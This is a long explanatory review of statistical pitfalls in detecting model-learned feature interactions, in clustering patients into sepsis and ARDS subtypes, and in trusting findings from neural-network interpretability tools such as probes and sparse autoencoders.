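This standard is too easy to meet. If a database recorded interactions for a random 10% of protein pairs, two proteins would share a partner among 100 others 63% of the time. The argument also conflicts with the definition of an interaction. If a risk equals A × B + B × C, raising A by one unit adds B to the risk whatever the value of C, so A and C do not interact. Chen and colleagues regard transitive interactions as non-additive, but they acknowledge that direct ones are more interesting and that Diamond cannot tell the two apart.

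A fairer literature search would include a control, like the random gene sets that Venet and colleagues used for cancer signatures. Someone who did not know which pairs Diamond had selected would search for those pairs and for an equal number of random pairs from the same data. If the random pairs had nearly as much support in the literature, the search would not be evidence for the method.

### How LENS tests for replication

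LENS divides the data into three equal parts and trains the same algorithm separately on two of them. It then takes four steps for every pair of features:

1. Build a table of the first model's average predictions and subtract the separate effects, as in the gene example.
2. Do the same for the second model, using the third part of the data to supply realistic values for the other features.
3. Measure how much of the first model's pattern appears in the second model.
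4. Test whether the reproduced part is larger than a minimum strength, and correct for all pairs with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure.

If the first model's pattern is +5, −5, −5 and +5 points and the second's is +4, −4, −4 and +4, the second model reproduces 4 of the 5 points, or 80% of the pattern. If the second model's signs are reversed, its interaction may be just as strong, but it does not confirm the first model's interaction.

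Gao and Sun illustrate this with 678,013 French car insurance policies. In one split of the data, the strongest interaction was between a car's age and its brand, and the second model reproduced 78% of it. The second model reproduced only 3% of the fifth strongest interaction, between the car's age and the region. Both models had learned regional corrections for new cars, sometimes from only a few hundred cars per region, and these corrections mostly did not match.

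The minimum strength is necessary because two models can make the same mistake, as in the decision-tree example. The reproduced interaction must exceed a quarter of its strength in the first model, a quarter of the typical strength over all pairs, and 2% of the spread of the first model's predictions. On data with 50 features and no interactions, neural networks made the same small errors so consistently that LENS returned an average of 403 of the 1,225 pairs without the 2% rule, compared with none in 20 runs with it.

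LENS's FDR guarantee treats the two models as fixed, so two new models could produce a different list. In the insurance data, 11 pairs passed in at least four of five random splits. But in data on 10,459 credit applications, LENS kept two pairs on average, and the lists from different splits shared almost no pairs.

LENS can also miss real interactions because its tables are averages. If gene A strengthens gene B's effect in men and weakens it equally in women, the average table can look additive.

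### How the methods compare

Gao and Sun compared the methods on simulated data with 20,000 rows, running each test 20 times. The first three tests in the table had 50 features. The benchmark is the set of ten formulas on which Chen and colleagues had tested Diamond. XGBoost is a popular program for gradient boosting. FAST adds pairs of features to an additive model and keeps the number of pairs that predicts best on validation data.

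| Method | No interactions: runs with any finding | Three interactions: false share | Correlated stand-ins: false share | Benchmark: false share | Benchmark: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS, XGBoost | 10% | 1% | 67% | 0% | 62% |
| LENS, neural network | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 66% |
| Diamond, XGBoost | 90% | 18% | 35% | 7% | 31% |
| Diamond, neural network | 65% | 14% | 12% | 10% | 29% |
| H-statistic, 100 refits | 100% | 96% | 99% | 72% | 96% |
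| iLOCO, data splitting | 45% | 98% | 99% | 67% | 60% |
| FAST | 30% | 85% | 48% | 51% | 90% |

On its own benchmark, Diamond kept the share of false discoveries between 7% and 10%, well below the 20% target and consistent with the original results. But on purely additive data, which contain no interactions, Diamond with XGBoost reported at least one pair in 90% of runs. Every reported pair was false, so the FDR was 90%.

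In 96% of these false pairs, both features had separate effects on the outcome. Gao and Sun explain that the fitted model had turned a small part of those effects into an interaction, as in the decision-tree example. Diamond removes separate effects from the scores, but it cannot correct a false interaction that the model has already learned. The knockoffs have no effects on the outcome, so similar false interactions cannot arise from them.

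With three real interactions and XGBoost, lowering the target from 20% to 5% reduced Diamond's false share only from 18% to 17%. The missing 1 in the formula probably contributes. Without it, if a list has four pairs and no knockoff pair scores as high, the estimated false share is zero, which meets any target.

The H-statistic and iLOCO usually found the three real interactions, but along with many false ones. iLOCO returned 399 pairs on average. Gao and Sun had to assume that the H-statistic is normally distributed when there are no interactions, because 100 refits cannot otherwise produce small enough p-values.

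LENS performed worst in a test where two features interacted and each had a noisy copy with a correlation of 0.9. With XGBoost, LENS nearly always reported the real pair along with two pairs that contained a copy, so two thirds of its list was false. With a neural network, it usually reported only the real pair. Diamond missed the real pair in 45% of runs with XGBoost and 80% with the neural network.

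The methods also test different null hypotheses. For Diamond, the null hypothesis is that an interaction adds no information about the outcome once the real interactions are known, so a stand-in counts as a false discovery. For LENS, it is that the second model does not reproduce the first model's pattern strongly enough. Both XGBoost models learned the stand-ins, so LENS was right to report them under this definition. Gao and Sun scored every method against the formula that generated the data, so LENS's stand-ins counted as false discoveries.

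Other choices favoured LENS. Its developers ran the comparison, designed most of the tests, and chose the 2% minimum using three trial runs. They define a "material" interaction as at least 2% of the spread in the outcome, which matches LENS's minimum. They report that LENS with XGBoost recovered 91% of the material interactions in the benchmark, compared with 45% for Diamond. Across all the real interactions, the figures are 62% and 31%, so LENS still found twice as many. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no reply from Diamond's developers and no independent comparison.

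### From the model to nature

An interaction that passes these tests can still come from an artefact or a confounder. In the insurance data, new cars of one brand had 0.45 claims per year of cover, against 0.08 for older cars of that brand and between 0.10 and 0.19 for new cars of other brands. The interaction is clear in the raw data, and both models learned it. But the people who drive the brand's new cars may differ from other drivers, so the interaction doesn't establish that the cars themselves are dangerous.

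*Mapping the Analytical Landscape of Gene–Diet Interactions in Epidemiology* gives a similar warning about medical data. It advises researchers to state in advance which effect they want to estimate and to confirm that effect in other data.

*Semiparametric discovery and estimation of interaction in mixed exposures using stochastic interventions* defines interaction in causal terms. Two exposures, such as two pollutants, interact if shifting both together would change the outcome by more or less than the sum of the changes from shifting each alone. The method ranks pairs of exposures on one part of the data and estimates the strongest on another, which avoids the bias from selecting and estimating on the same data. The estimate is causal only if the researchers have measured the important confounders.

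An experiment can directly test a claimed interaction between genes. *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy* used a version of random forests to search 1,405 DNA variants for interactions related to heart size, and treated the results as candidates for further study. To test one pair of genes, a laboratory needs four groups of cells: one unaltered, one with only the first gene altered, one with only the second altered, and one with both altered. The results fill in the same two-by-two table as the model's predictions.

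## Are the patient groups found by clustering real?

Medical researchers use clustering to divide patients with one diagnosis into subtypes, hoping that each subtype needs its own treatment. But a clustering algorithm returns groups whether or not any exist, and an ordinary statistical test will then show significant differences between them. This raises three separate questions. Are the groups distinct, with few patients in between? Would clustering another hospital's patients produce the same groups? Is the grouping useful? It can be useful even when patients vary continuously.

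The best-known grouping of sepsis patients reproduced poorly at three European sites. As of early December 2026, no completed trial seems to have shown that patients do better when doctors choose treatment by a subtype found by clustering.

### One group cut in two

Suppose a blood marker follows a single normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a team measures it in 100 patients. The team splits the sample at its mean, which is roughly what a clustering algorithm does when set to find two clusters. The upper half averages about 0.8 and the lower half about −0.8, a difference of 1.6. Each half has a standard deviation of only 0.6, so the standard error of the difference is 0.6 × √(1/50 + 1/50), or 0.12. An ordinary t-test divides 1.6 by 0.12, giving a t of about 13 and a p-value below 10⁻²⁰. With 1,000 patients, t would be about 42.

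This is double dipping, which means using the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it without correcting for the choice. The t-test assumes that somebody defined the groups before seeing the marker, but *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) points out that the clustering itself makes the groups differ. Breiman called double dipping "a quiet scandal in the statistical community" in 1992, and *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) reports that it is still common. For example, biologists often cluster cells by gene activity and then test which genes differ between the clusters.

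A second team with 100 new patients would split them at almost the same marker value. The two teams' rules would put about 95% of patients in the same half, so a grouping can be highly reproducible even when the patients really form a single group.

### Why holding back patients does not help

Splitting the patients into two sets doesn't solve this problem, although it does protect a team that is choosing features. Suppose the team finds the cut in 50 patients and tests the difference in the other 50. It first has to assign the held-out patients to clusters by checking whether their marker is above or below the cut. The difference is again about 1.6, and t is about 9. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) found the same problem in simulations with two features.

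The team can use held-out patients to compare the clusters on an outcome the algorithm did not use, such as survival. That test is valid, but a difference in survival does not show that the groups are distinct. If the marker measures how ill people are, more patients will die in the upper half than in the lower half, even if severity varies smoothly.

### A test that allows for the clustering

Selective inference corrects for the choice of hypothesis by considering only those datasets that would have led to the same choice. Gao, Bien and Witten applied it to hierarchical clustering, which starts with every patient as a separate cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. Their test has four steps:

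1. Cluster the patients and measure the distance between the centres of two clusters.
2. Imagine moving those two clusters closer together or further apart, with everything else in the data unchanged.
3. Find the distances at which the algorithm would still return the same clusters.
4. Considering only those distances, calculate how often chance would produce one at least as large as the real one.

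The same reasoning applies to the marker that the team cut at its mean. Among 100 patients, the one nearest the cut is typically about 0.0125 away. If the two halves move toward each other by more than 0.025 in total, that patient crosses the cut and the clusters change. The same clusters therefore appear only when the difference is at least 1.575, just below the observed 1.6. Chance would almost never produce a difference that large between groups defined in advance, but about 37% of the differences that reach 1.575 by chance would also reach 1.6. The p-value is therefore 0.37, and the team has no evidence of two groups. If there were a gap in the data and the nearest patient were 0.1 from the cut, the p-value would be about 0.0005.

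Gao and colleagues tried the selective test on 600 immune cells of a single type, memory T cells. Hierarchical clustering divided them into three clusters. The ordinary test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of clusters, while the selective test gave 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. When they mixed cells of three different types, the selective test's p-values were all below 10⁻²⁷.

The test can also miss real differences. Gao and colleagues clustered 107 penguins by bill and flipper length. The selective test correctly found no difference between two clusters of the same species, but it also found no significant difference for three of the five pairs of clusters from different species. In those three pairs, the clusters were only slightly further apart than the minimum distance at which the algorithm would have returned them. The method in *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) gains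 substantial power to detect real differences by adding randomness to the clustering. Chen and Witten developed a selective test in 2023 for k-means, an algorithm that divides patients into a chosen number of clusters around average profiles.

The selective test also assumes that the team knows the noise level, meaning how much the measurements vary by chance. The noise level in the marker example is 1, but the team would get 0.6 if they estimated it from the spread within the two halves. The test would then report a false difference in about a third of studies instead of 5%. Gao and colleagues proved that an estimate that is too high keeps this rate at or below 5% in large samples, though it makes real differences harder to detect.

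The noise level chosen also determines what the test can show. If it covers only measurement error, the test may correctly detect a difference between two clusters' true averages even though patients vary continuously, with no gap between the clusters. To compare the clusters with a single bell-shaped group, the noise level has to include the ordinary variation between patients.

### Splitting each measurement

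Data thinning divides every measurement into two parts instead of dividing the patients. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (2023) describes how to do this for several types of data. For a normally distributed marker with value x, the team draws a random number z from a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation equal to half the noise level. The two parts are

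x/2 + z and x/2 − z.

For example, if x is 1.2 and z is 0.3, the parts are 0.9 and 0.3. The random numbers make the chance errors in the two parts independent. The team clusters the patients by their first parts and compares the clusters on the second parts. Every patient has both parts, so the team doesn't have to assign new patients to clusters. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) shows that ordinary sample splitting and data thinning are special cases of one general method.

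Count splitting does the same for counts, such as the number of RNA molecules from one gene in a cell. In effect, the team tosses a coin for each molecule to decide which part it goes into. The two parts are independent if the counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If the counts vary more than that, a cell with a high count in one part tends to have a high count in the other.

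For a normal marker, thinning again requires the right noise level. If the team used a noise level of 0.6 instead of 1 in the one-group example, the two parts would correlate at about 0.47, and comparing the clusters on the second parts would give a t of about 4. Thinning also reduces power, because each part contains half the information. Two groups whose averages are 3 standard deviations apart in the full data are about 2.1 apart in each part.

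### Comparing patients with synthetic data

Researchers can also check whether the real patients look more clustered than synthetic data containing only one group. They fit a single distribution to the real data, draw a synthetic dataset of the same size from it, cluster that dataset in the same way and measure how well the clusters separate. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of all datasets, including the real one, whose clusters separate at least as well as those in the real data. In the marker example, the synthetic datasets would also give a t of about 13, so the real result would not be unusual.

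Gao and colleagues cite several older tests of this kind, which check whether the data as a whole contain more than one group, while the selective test compares two particular clusters. The results of the older tests depend on the shape of the synthetic distribution. Results of many blood tests have a long tail of high values, so a single group of real patients may look more clustered than synthetic patients drawn from a normal distribution.

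### Four types of sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening failure of organs caused by the body's response to an infection. Decades of trials tested drugs against it in broad groups of patients, mostly without success, and one possible reason is that these groups mixed patients who needed different treatments. Seymour, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Derivation, Validation, and Potential Treatment Implications of Novel Clinical Phenotypes for Sepsis*, looked for subtypes in a project called SENECA. They studied 20,189 cases from 12 Pennsylvania hospitals between 2010 and 2012, using 29 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results from the first six hours. K-means clustering, repeated on resampled data, gave four types:

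| Type | Typical features | Share of cases | Died within 28 days, 2010–2012 | Died within 28 days, 2013–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | Fewest abnormal results | 33% | 5% | 9% |
| β | Older, more chronic illness, kidney problems | 27% | 13% | 11% |
| γ | More inflammation, lung problems | 27% | 24% | 9% |
| δ | Liver problems, shock | 13% | 40% | 29% |

The last column comes from a second set of 43,086 cases at the same hospitals. Seymour and colleagues clustered this set separately and again found four types with similar sizes and features. The death rates were less consistent. The rate for γ fell from 24% to 9%, and only δ still stood out from the others.

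Seymour and colleagues also found similar groups when they used a second method, latent class analysis, and when they left out variables with many missing values. They then assigned 583 patients with pneumonia and 4,737 patients from three treatment trials to the nearest of the four types. Of 27 blood markers of the body's response, 23 differed between the types in at least one study.

These checks are good evidence that the grouping was fairly stable at the Pennsylvania hospitals, but weak evidence that four distinct groups exist. Assigning every new patient to the nearest type usually puts some patients in all four, even if most lie near the boundaries. Latent class models usually assume that the variables are unrelated within each class, so if many variables rise and fall together with severity, it may take several classes to describe one continuous range. Differences in blood markers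 and deaths would also appear if the algorithm had divided such a range into four.

Seymour and colleagues suggested that the types might explain why sepsis trials have had conflicting results. They resampled the 1,341 patients in a trial of early goal-directed therapy, an intensive treatment protocol for septic shock, to simulate new versions of the trial. With the original mix of types, no simulated trial showed a benefit. When α patients formed the majority, 35% showed a benefit, and when half the patients were δ, more than 60% showed harm. But all 10,000 simulations in each scenario reused the same patients. If δ patients on the protocol did badly by chance in the original trial, the simulations would reproduce that result. The effect of treatment differed significantly between the types in only one of the three trials. Seymour and colleagues did not correct for multiple tests, and they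 call their findings exploratory.

### Do the sepsis types appear elsewhere?

Yoon, Sjöholm and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Validation of Clinical Sepsis Phenotypes*, repeated the SENECA method on 30,865 cases in Stockholm, 15,575 in Oxford and 1,806 in Oslo. They clustered the patients at each site into four types and matched these as closely as possible to the original SENECA types, α, β, γ and δ. They also assigned every patient to the nearest original type and compared the two labels.

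Agreement was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.32 in Stockholm, 0.37 in Oslo and 0.40 in Oxford. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. By comparison, the two teams that cut a single normal distribution at its mean would reach a kappa of about 0.9. When Yoon and colleagues classified the Stockholm patients using the types from all four places, only 41% got matching labels every time.

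The groups at different sites still shared some features. The Oxford and Stockholm groupings both included a group of younger patients with low blood counts and another group with liver problems and high lactate, a sign of poor oxygen supply. They also agreed better with each other than with SENECA's grouping.

Sepsis may still have distinct subtypes, despite the failure to reproduce the SENECA types. Some measurements differed between the hospitals, and patients may have arrived at different stages of illness. In SENECA, 12 of the 29 variables were also missing for more than half of the patients, so the researchers filled in estimated values. Yoon and colleagues looked only for four clusters, to repeat the original method, and they acknowledge that four may be the wrong number. Still, a doctor outside Pennsylvania has little reason to rely on the four types.

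*Treatment effect of intravenous high-dose selenium in sepsis phenotypes* applied the SENECA types to patients in another trial and found no difference in long-term mortality between the types. Early mortality in the α type was 20.8%, compared with 5% to 16% in the original study.

Other researchers have found different numbers of groups. *Prediction-guided clustering for sepsis phenotyping* reports six in both a Dutch and an American database. *Derivation of a novel clinical phenotype of sepsis in critically ill patients* divides 348 Chinese patients into three groups, although one of its measures supported two, three or four equally well.

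*Deciphering the impact of sepsis phenotypes on improving clinical outcome predictions* also chose three groups, with a silhouette score of 0.26. This score compares how close patients are to their own cluster and to the nearest other cluster, and its maximum is 1. A single normally distributed variable has no distinct groups, yet splitting it at its mean gives a score of about 0.55. Scores from datasets with different numbers of variables are not directly comparable, but the example shows that a team cannot tell from the score alone whether it has found distinct groups.

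A narrower diagnosis may give more consistent results. *Plasma proteomics defines two reproducible subphenotypes of sepsis-associated acute kidney injury* used blood proteins to divide patients with kidney damage from sepsis into two groups, and reports finding them in three cohorts of 319, 169 and 611 patients. This is encouraging evidence that the groups are reproducible, but the analysis was limited to two to six clusters, so a single group was not a possible result.

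### Two types of lung failure

Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) is severe lung failure in which fluid leaks into the air sacs. In 2014, Calfee and colleagues used latent class analysis on data from two trials and found two types of ARDS. Patients with the hyperinflammatory type had more inflammation and shock than those with the hypoinflammatory type. Later researchers developed simpler models that assign patients to these types.

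*Bedside identification of subphenotypes in acute respiratory failure (PHIND)* (2026) tested one such model at hospitals in the United Kingdom and Ireland. The model used two inflammatory proteins and blood bicarbonate, and the protein test took about an hour. Of 490 patients with ARDS or similar breathing failure, 18% were hyperinflammatory. Within 60 days, 51% of the hyperinflammatory patients died, compared with 28% of the others. Randox, which makes the protein test, helped fund the study.

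*Inflammatory phenotypes in acute respiratory distress syndrome* applied a larger model to 938 patients in an American database and classified 35% as hyperinflammatory. These patients also had more abnormal blood results. The two studies show that such models can identify sicker patients in new hospitals. But they cannot show that a gap separates the two types, because the models assign every patient to one type or the other whether or not a gap exists.

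Villar, Szakmany and colleagues (2025), in *ARDS Subphenotypes as a Guide to Therapy and Enrollment into Therapeutic Trials*, argue against using the two types in practice. They point out that more than 70% of the patients in the original trials had sepsis or pneumonia, so the types may reflect the response to infection rather than anything specific to ARDS. They also note that a patient's condition can change considerably within 24 hours of routine care, and ask why there should be two types rather than three. Their claim that nobody had validated the types in outside patients is hard to defend after the 2026 studies, but those studies don't answer their other objections.

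### Have trials treated patients by subtype?

Re-analyses of older ARDS trials suggest that the two types may need different treatment. *Clinical Phenotyping in Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* describes a trial of the statin simvastatin in which 32% of hyperinflammatory patients on the drug died within 28 days, compared with 45% on placebo. In hypoinflammatory patients, the rates were 17% and 16%. But *Advances in acute respiratory distress syndrome* reports that a trial of another statin, rosuvastatin, found no such benefit in hyperinflammatory patients.

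The same review describes a trial that gave some patients less fluid than others. Among hyperinflammatory patients, 40% died within 90 days with less fluid and 50% with more. Among hypoinflammatory patients, 26% died with less fluid and 18% with more. These results need to be tested in new trials, because the researchers divided the patients into types only after the original trials had ended.

Villar and colleagues reported in August 2025 that the PANTHER trial was testing simvastatin and other drugs in the two ARDS types. *Acute respiratory distress syndrome subphenotypes*, an October 2026 review, concludes that doctors still need prospective randomised trials before they can use the types to choose drugs.

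The most encouraging trial in sepsis, ImmunoSep, selected patients by fixed cut-offs on two blood markers instead of by clustering (*Personalized sepsis therapy and modern trial designs*). Patients with very high ferritin, a sign of excessive inflammation, received either anakinra, which blocks an inflammatory signal, or a placebo. Patients whose immune cells carried too little of the protein HLA-DR, a sign of a weakened immune system, received either interferon gamma or a placebo. In an earlier pilot study, about a third of patients fit neither group.

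*Precision medicine in sepsis* (Martin-Loeches and Zhang, 2026) reports the trial's results for 276 patients. Organ function improved by the required amount in 35.1% of treated patients and 17.9% of those on placebo, but deaths within 28 days did not differ significantly. The trial supports the combined strategy, but it does not show that the drugs work better in the selected patients than in those it excluded. Another trial, ASTONISH, tested nangibotide in patients selected by a different blood marker and missed its main target at the planned cut-off.

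### Useful groups without natural boundaries

Doctors treat high blood pressure above a threshold, although blood pressure varies continuously across the population. A sepsis subtype could likewise be useful even if no gap separates its patients from others, but it would have to identify patients who benefit more from a treatment. Martin-Loeches and Zhang warn that a group with a higher death rate does not necessarily respond better to any particular drug.

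A label also discards information. When a team cuts a normally distributed marker at its mean, the two-way label captures only about 64% of the marker's variation. Patients just above and just below the cut get different labels despite having nearly the same value, while a patient just above it gets the same label as the patient with the highest value.

Some researchers therefore measure where each patient lies on a continuous scale. Martin-Loeches and Zhang describe SUBSPACE, a project that combined gene-activity data from 37 cohorts and scored how disturbed two branches of each patient's immune system were. The scores were associated with severity of illness in several groups of critically ill patients, but prospective trials still need to test their links with treatment response. Martin-Loeches and Zhang recommend analysing markers as continuous measurements before choosing a threshold,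 and checking whether the markers improve treatment decisions that already take severity of illness into account.

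## Can findings read from inside a neural network be trusted?

Findings read from inside a neural network can be useful leads, but coming from inside the network doesn't make them more trustworthy than other findings. The usual tools return plausible results even from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Comparing a trained network with random ones removes many of these false findings about what the network has learned. A claim about a disease also has to be tested on new patients. The most prominent recent medical example, a possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease, was checked this way in only 25 people.

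### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A foundation model is a large neural network that learns general patterns from a huge dataset, often by predicting missing or upcoming parts of the data. Language models learn from text, while biological ones learn from DNA, proteins or the gene activity of single cells. Researchers then adapt the model to a particular task, such as recognising a disease, for which they usually have far less data.

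Each layer of the network turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers use two main tools to find out what information the activations contain.

A probe is a small model that predicts a known property from the activations. If a probe can predict the length of a piece of DNA, the activations contain information about length, but the network may not use it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that can find properties nobody specified in advance. It rewrites the activations as a longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and learns to reconstruct the original activations from that list. For example, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) turned 1,152 activations into 4,608 numbers, of which at most 32 could be nonzero at once. Each position in the longer list is an internal feature, which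 researchers label by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. One of Kendiukhov's internal features responded most to genes involved in cell division.

### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026), the interpretability company Goodfire used both tools to study Pleiades, a foundation model from the biology company Prima Mente. Pleiades has 7 billion parameters and was trained on human DNA sequences and their methylation, the pattern of small chemical tags that help control which genes are active.

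Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's from these fragments, using blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had the disease, and the patients and controls were similar in age and sex.

Goodfire first trained probes on Pleiades's last layer. The probes predicted a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but its location in the genome less well. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradients to estimate how much each internal feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. This was unexpected because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length.

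So far, this was a finding about one classifier. To turn it into a testable claim about patients, Goodfire calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average, in each of 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 candidate measurements. Goodfire resampled the training data 100 times, kept the 11 measurements selected in at least 90 of the resamples, and used them in a logistic regression. It then tested this simple model on 25 people from a separate cohort called OPTIMA, and did the same for two kinds of measurement that earlier studies had used:

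| Measurements in the model | AUROC on 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random person with the disease above a random person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

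### How strong is the evidence?

The interval for fragment length lies above 0.5, so the model probably generalizes to the second cohort, but the interval extends from barely better than guessing to almost perfect. It also overlaps with the interval for methylation, so the results don't establish that fragment length is the better predictor. If the two scores were independent, the difference of 0.23 would be only about 1.4 standard errors. Both scores come from the same 25 people, so comparing the two models person by person could be more precise.

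Goodfire's selection step resembles stability selection. But all the resamples come from the same people, so recurring in 90 of 100 does not by itself limit the chance that a measurement is a false discovery. Suppose each resample kept every measurement that passed an uncorrected test at 0.05. Even if none of the 2,478 measurements were linked to Alzheimer's, about three would recur in at least 90 resamples on average. The test on OPTIMA is better evidence, although it assesses the 11 measurements together and can't show which of them matter.

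Goodfire also tested its final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, and the AUROC was 0.51 (0.41–0.62). Goodfire suggests the signal may therefore be specific to Alzheimer's, but a classifier that relied on some peculiarity of the Alzheimer's cohorts would also fail on the Parkinson's data.

Goodfire calls the work an early proof of concept and notes that the training data came from a single cohort. It also says that fragment length may reflect the disease, a confounder or an artefact of data collection. For instance, if clinics stored patients' blood differently from other people's, the DNA might break down differently. OPTIMA differed from the first cohort in age and method of diagnosis, which makes some artefacts less likely, but both cohorts could share a bias. Goodfire said that validation in larger cohorts was under way.

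The trade magazine GEN stated the finding more strongly, writing that Pleiades had "demonstrated" that fragmentation patterns can act as a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's. It also reported that Pleiades was being used in a clinical study at 15 sites in the United Kingdom. That study could provide much better evidence if it tests the fragment-length model separately from the full Pleiades classifier.

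### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis tested many places in its brain, without correcting for the number of tests, and found some where activity seemed to respond to the task. The researchers left out the correction to show how easily this produces false findings.

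*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, since revised) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. It cites studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods produced plausible explanations for networks with random weights. In its own demonstration, a randomly initialised version of the language model BERT processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

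Correcting for multiple tests would probably remove the individual correlations but not the probe's success. Random layers transform a sentence but preserve some of the information in it. A review containing "awful" still produces different activations from one containing "wonderful", so a probe can learn to tell them apart. The activations do contain information that separates the reviews, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned about sentiment.

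*The Dead Salmons* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail. A multiple-testing correction solves only part of the first:

| Failure | Example | Does a multiple-testing correction remove it? | What else helps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result is due to chance or changes from run to run | Only errors from running many tests | More data, repeated runs, confidence intervals |
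| Misspecification | A linear explanation fits a non-linear network badly | No | Reporting how badly the best explanation fits |
| Non-identifiability | Several conflicting explanations fit equally well | No | Experiments that distinguish between them |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe can read a concept, and researchers conclude that the network computes it | No | Often, a comparison with random networks |

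*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the same language model from different random starting points, and only 1.1% to 3.9% of the internal features in one autoencoder had a close match in another. A second autoencoder trained on Pleiades might therefore produce a different set of nine features, even if those features also tracked fragment length.

*The Dead Salmons* considers the deepest problem to be non-identifiability, which means that the same data fit more than one explanation. It gives the example of a small network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher who switches off B finds that A is enough to produce the right output, and could conclude that A is the mechanism. Another who switches off A could conclude the same about B. More data of the same kind would not settle the disagreement. But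 forcing either unit to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which shows that both units affect the output. In a large network, researchers may not know which experiments would reveal a second mechanism like this.

### Comparing a network with random versions of itself

To test what a network has learned, *The Dead Salmons* proposes running the same analysis on the network and on many copies of it with randomised weights. As in the conditional randomisation test, the p-value comes from counting how many of the random networks score at least as high as the trained one. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is (1 + 0) / (1 + 20), or 0.048. With 100, it is about 0.01. The random networks need no training, but researchers must repeat the whole analysis on each.

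This test changed the results of three experiments, each with 100 random networks:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on random networks.
- **Parts of speech.** Probes on all layers again seemed successful, but only those on the middle layers beat the random networks.
- **Geography.** Probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names in a small language model. The initial representations of the words, before any further layers, already explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the difference was clear, so the trained layers had added something.

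The test takes much more computation when researchers examine many internal features. With a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 features, they would have to analyse almost 20,000 random networks.

A completely randomised network is also an easy standard to beat. Researchers can instead randomise only one part of the network, or compare the trained network with an earlier, partly trained version, and each comparison tests a different claim.

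In the Alzheimer's study, a probe could probably read fragment length from a random version of Pleiades too, because a longer fragment gives the network more letters to process. The probe result is therefore weak evidence that Pleiades learned anything special about length. Fragment length could still be a good sign of Alzheimer's, but only data from patients can test that.

### Knockoffs for internal features

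*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (November 2025) used knockoffs to control the FDR when selecting internal features. It ran 4,096 film-review sentences, labelled positive or negative, through the small language model Pythia-70M. Out of 32,768 features, it considered the 512 with the highest average activity. The knockoff filter selected 129 of these at a target FDR of 10%.

In this study, an internal feature is "real" if it adds information about the sentence's label beyond what the other 511 features provide. The labels came from the dataset, not from Pythia's output, so the result is about how the activations relate to those labels. It doesn't show that Pythia uses the selected features to judge sentiment, and the paper acknowledges that association does not imply causal importance. Because random networks also preserve information about sentiment, the filter could correctly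 select internal features from a network that had learned nothing.

The same applies to biology. If the labels were diagnoses, a "real" internal feature would be one that helps predict the diagnosis in that dataset. It could reflect the disease or the hospital that collected the sample.

The FDR may also have been above 10%. The study made its knockoffs as if the internal features followed a joint normal distribution, but they are often zero. One of the top three was active in only 5.2% of sentences. The study did not check how much this mismatch affected the error rate.

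The paper also draws some conclusions that its method doesn't support:

- It treats the 383 unselected features as noise. A test with limited power can miss real features, especially when they overlap with others.
- It calls features that score well below their knockoffs misleading. But irrelevant features score below their knockoffs about half the time by chance.
- It points out that the selected features' average score was 5.4 times the average size of the rejected features' scores. This is partly double dipping, because the filter selected features for their high scores. Selecting the top quarter of pure noise would give a ratio of about 2.

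### Does the network use what the test finds?

To test whether a network uses an internal feature, researchers can change that feature and see how the output changes. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared this approach with selection by association. In one example, a language model completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A method that used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure had selected 39 features for this kind of question. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", but setting the 23rd to zero raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%.

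Guo and colleagues picked that example after seeing their overall results, but the wider pattern was similar. In four language models, they used associations to predict whether switching off an internal feature would raise or lower the output. When switching off a feature had an effect, these predictions were right about the direction in only 17% to 35% of cases. This is worse than guessing, partly because the researchers counted predictions of no effect as wrong. Predictions from the models' gradients were right in 91% to 97% of cases.

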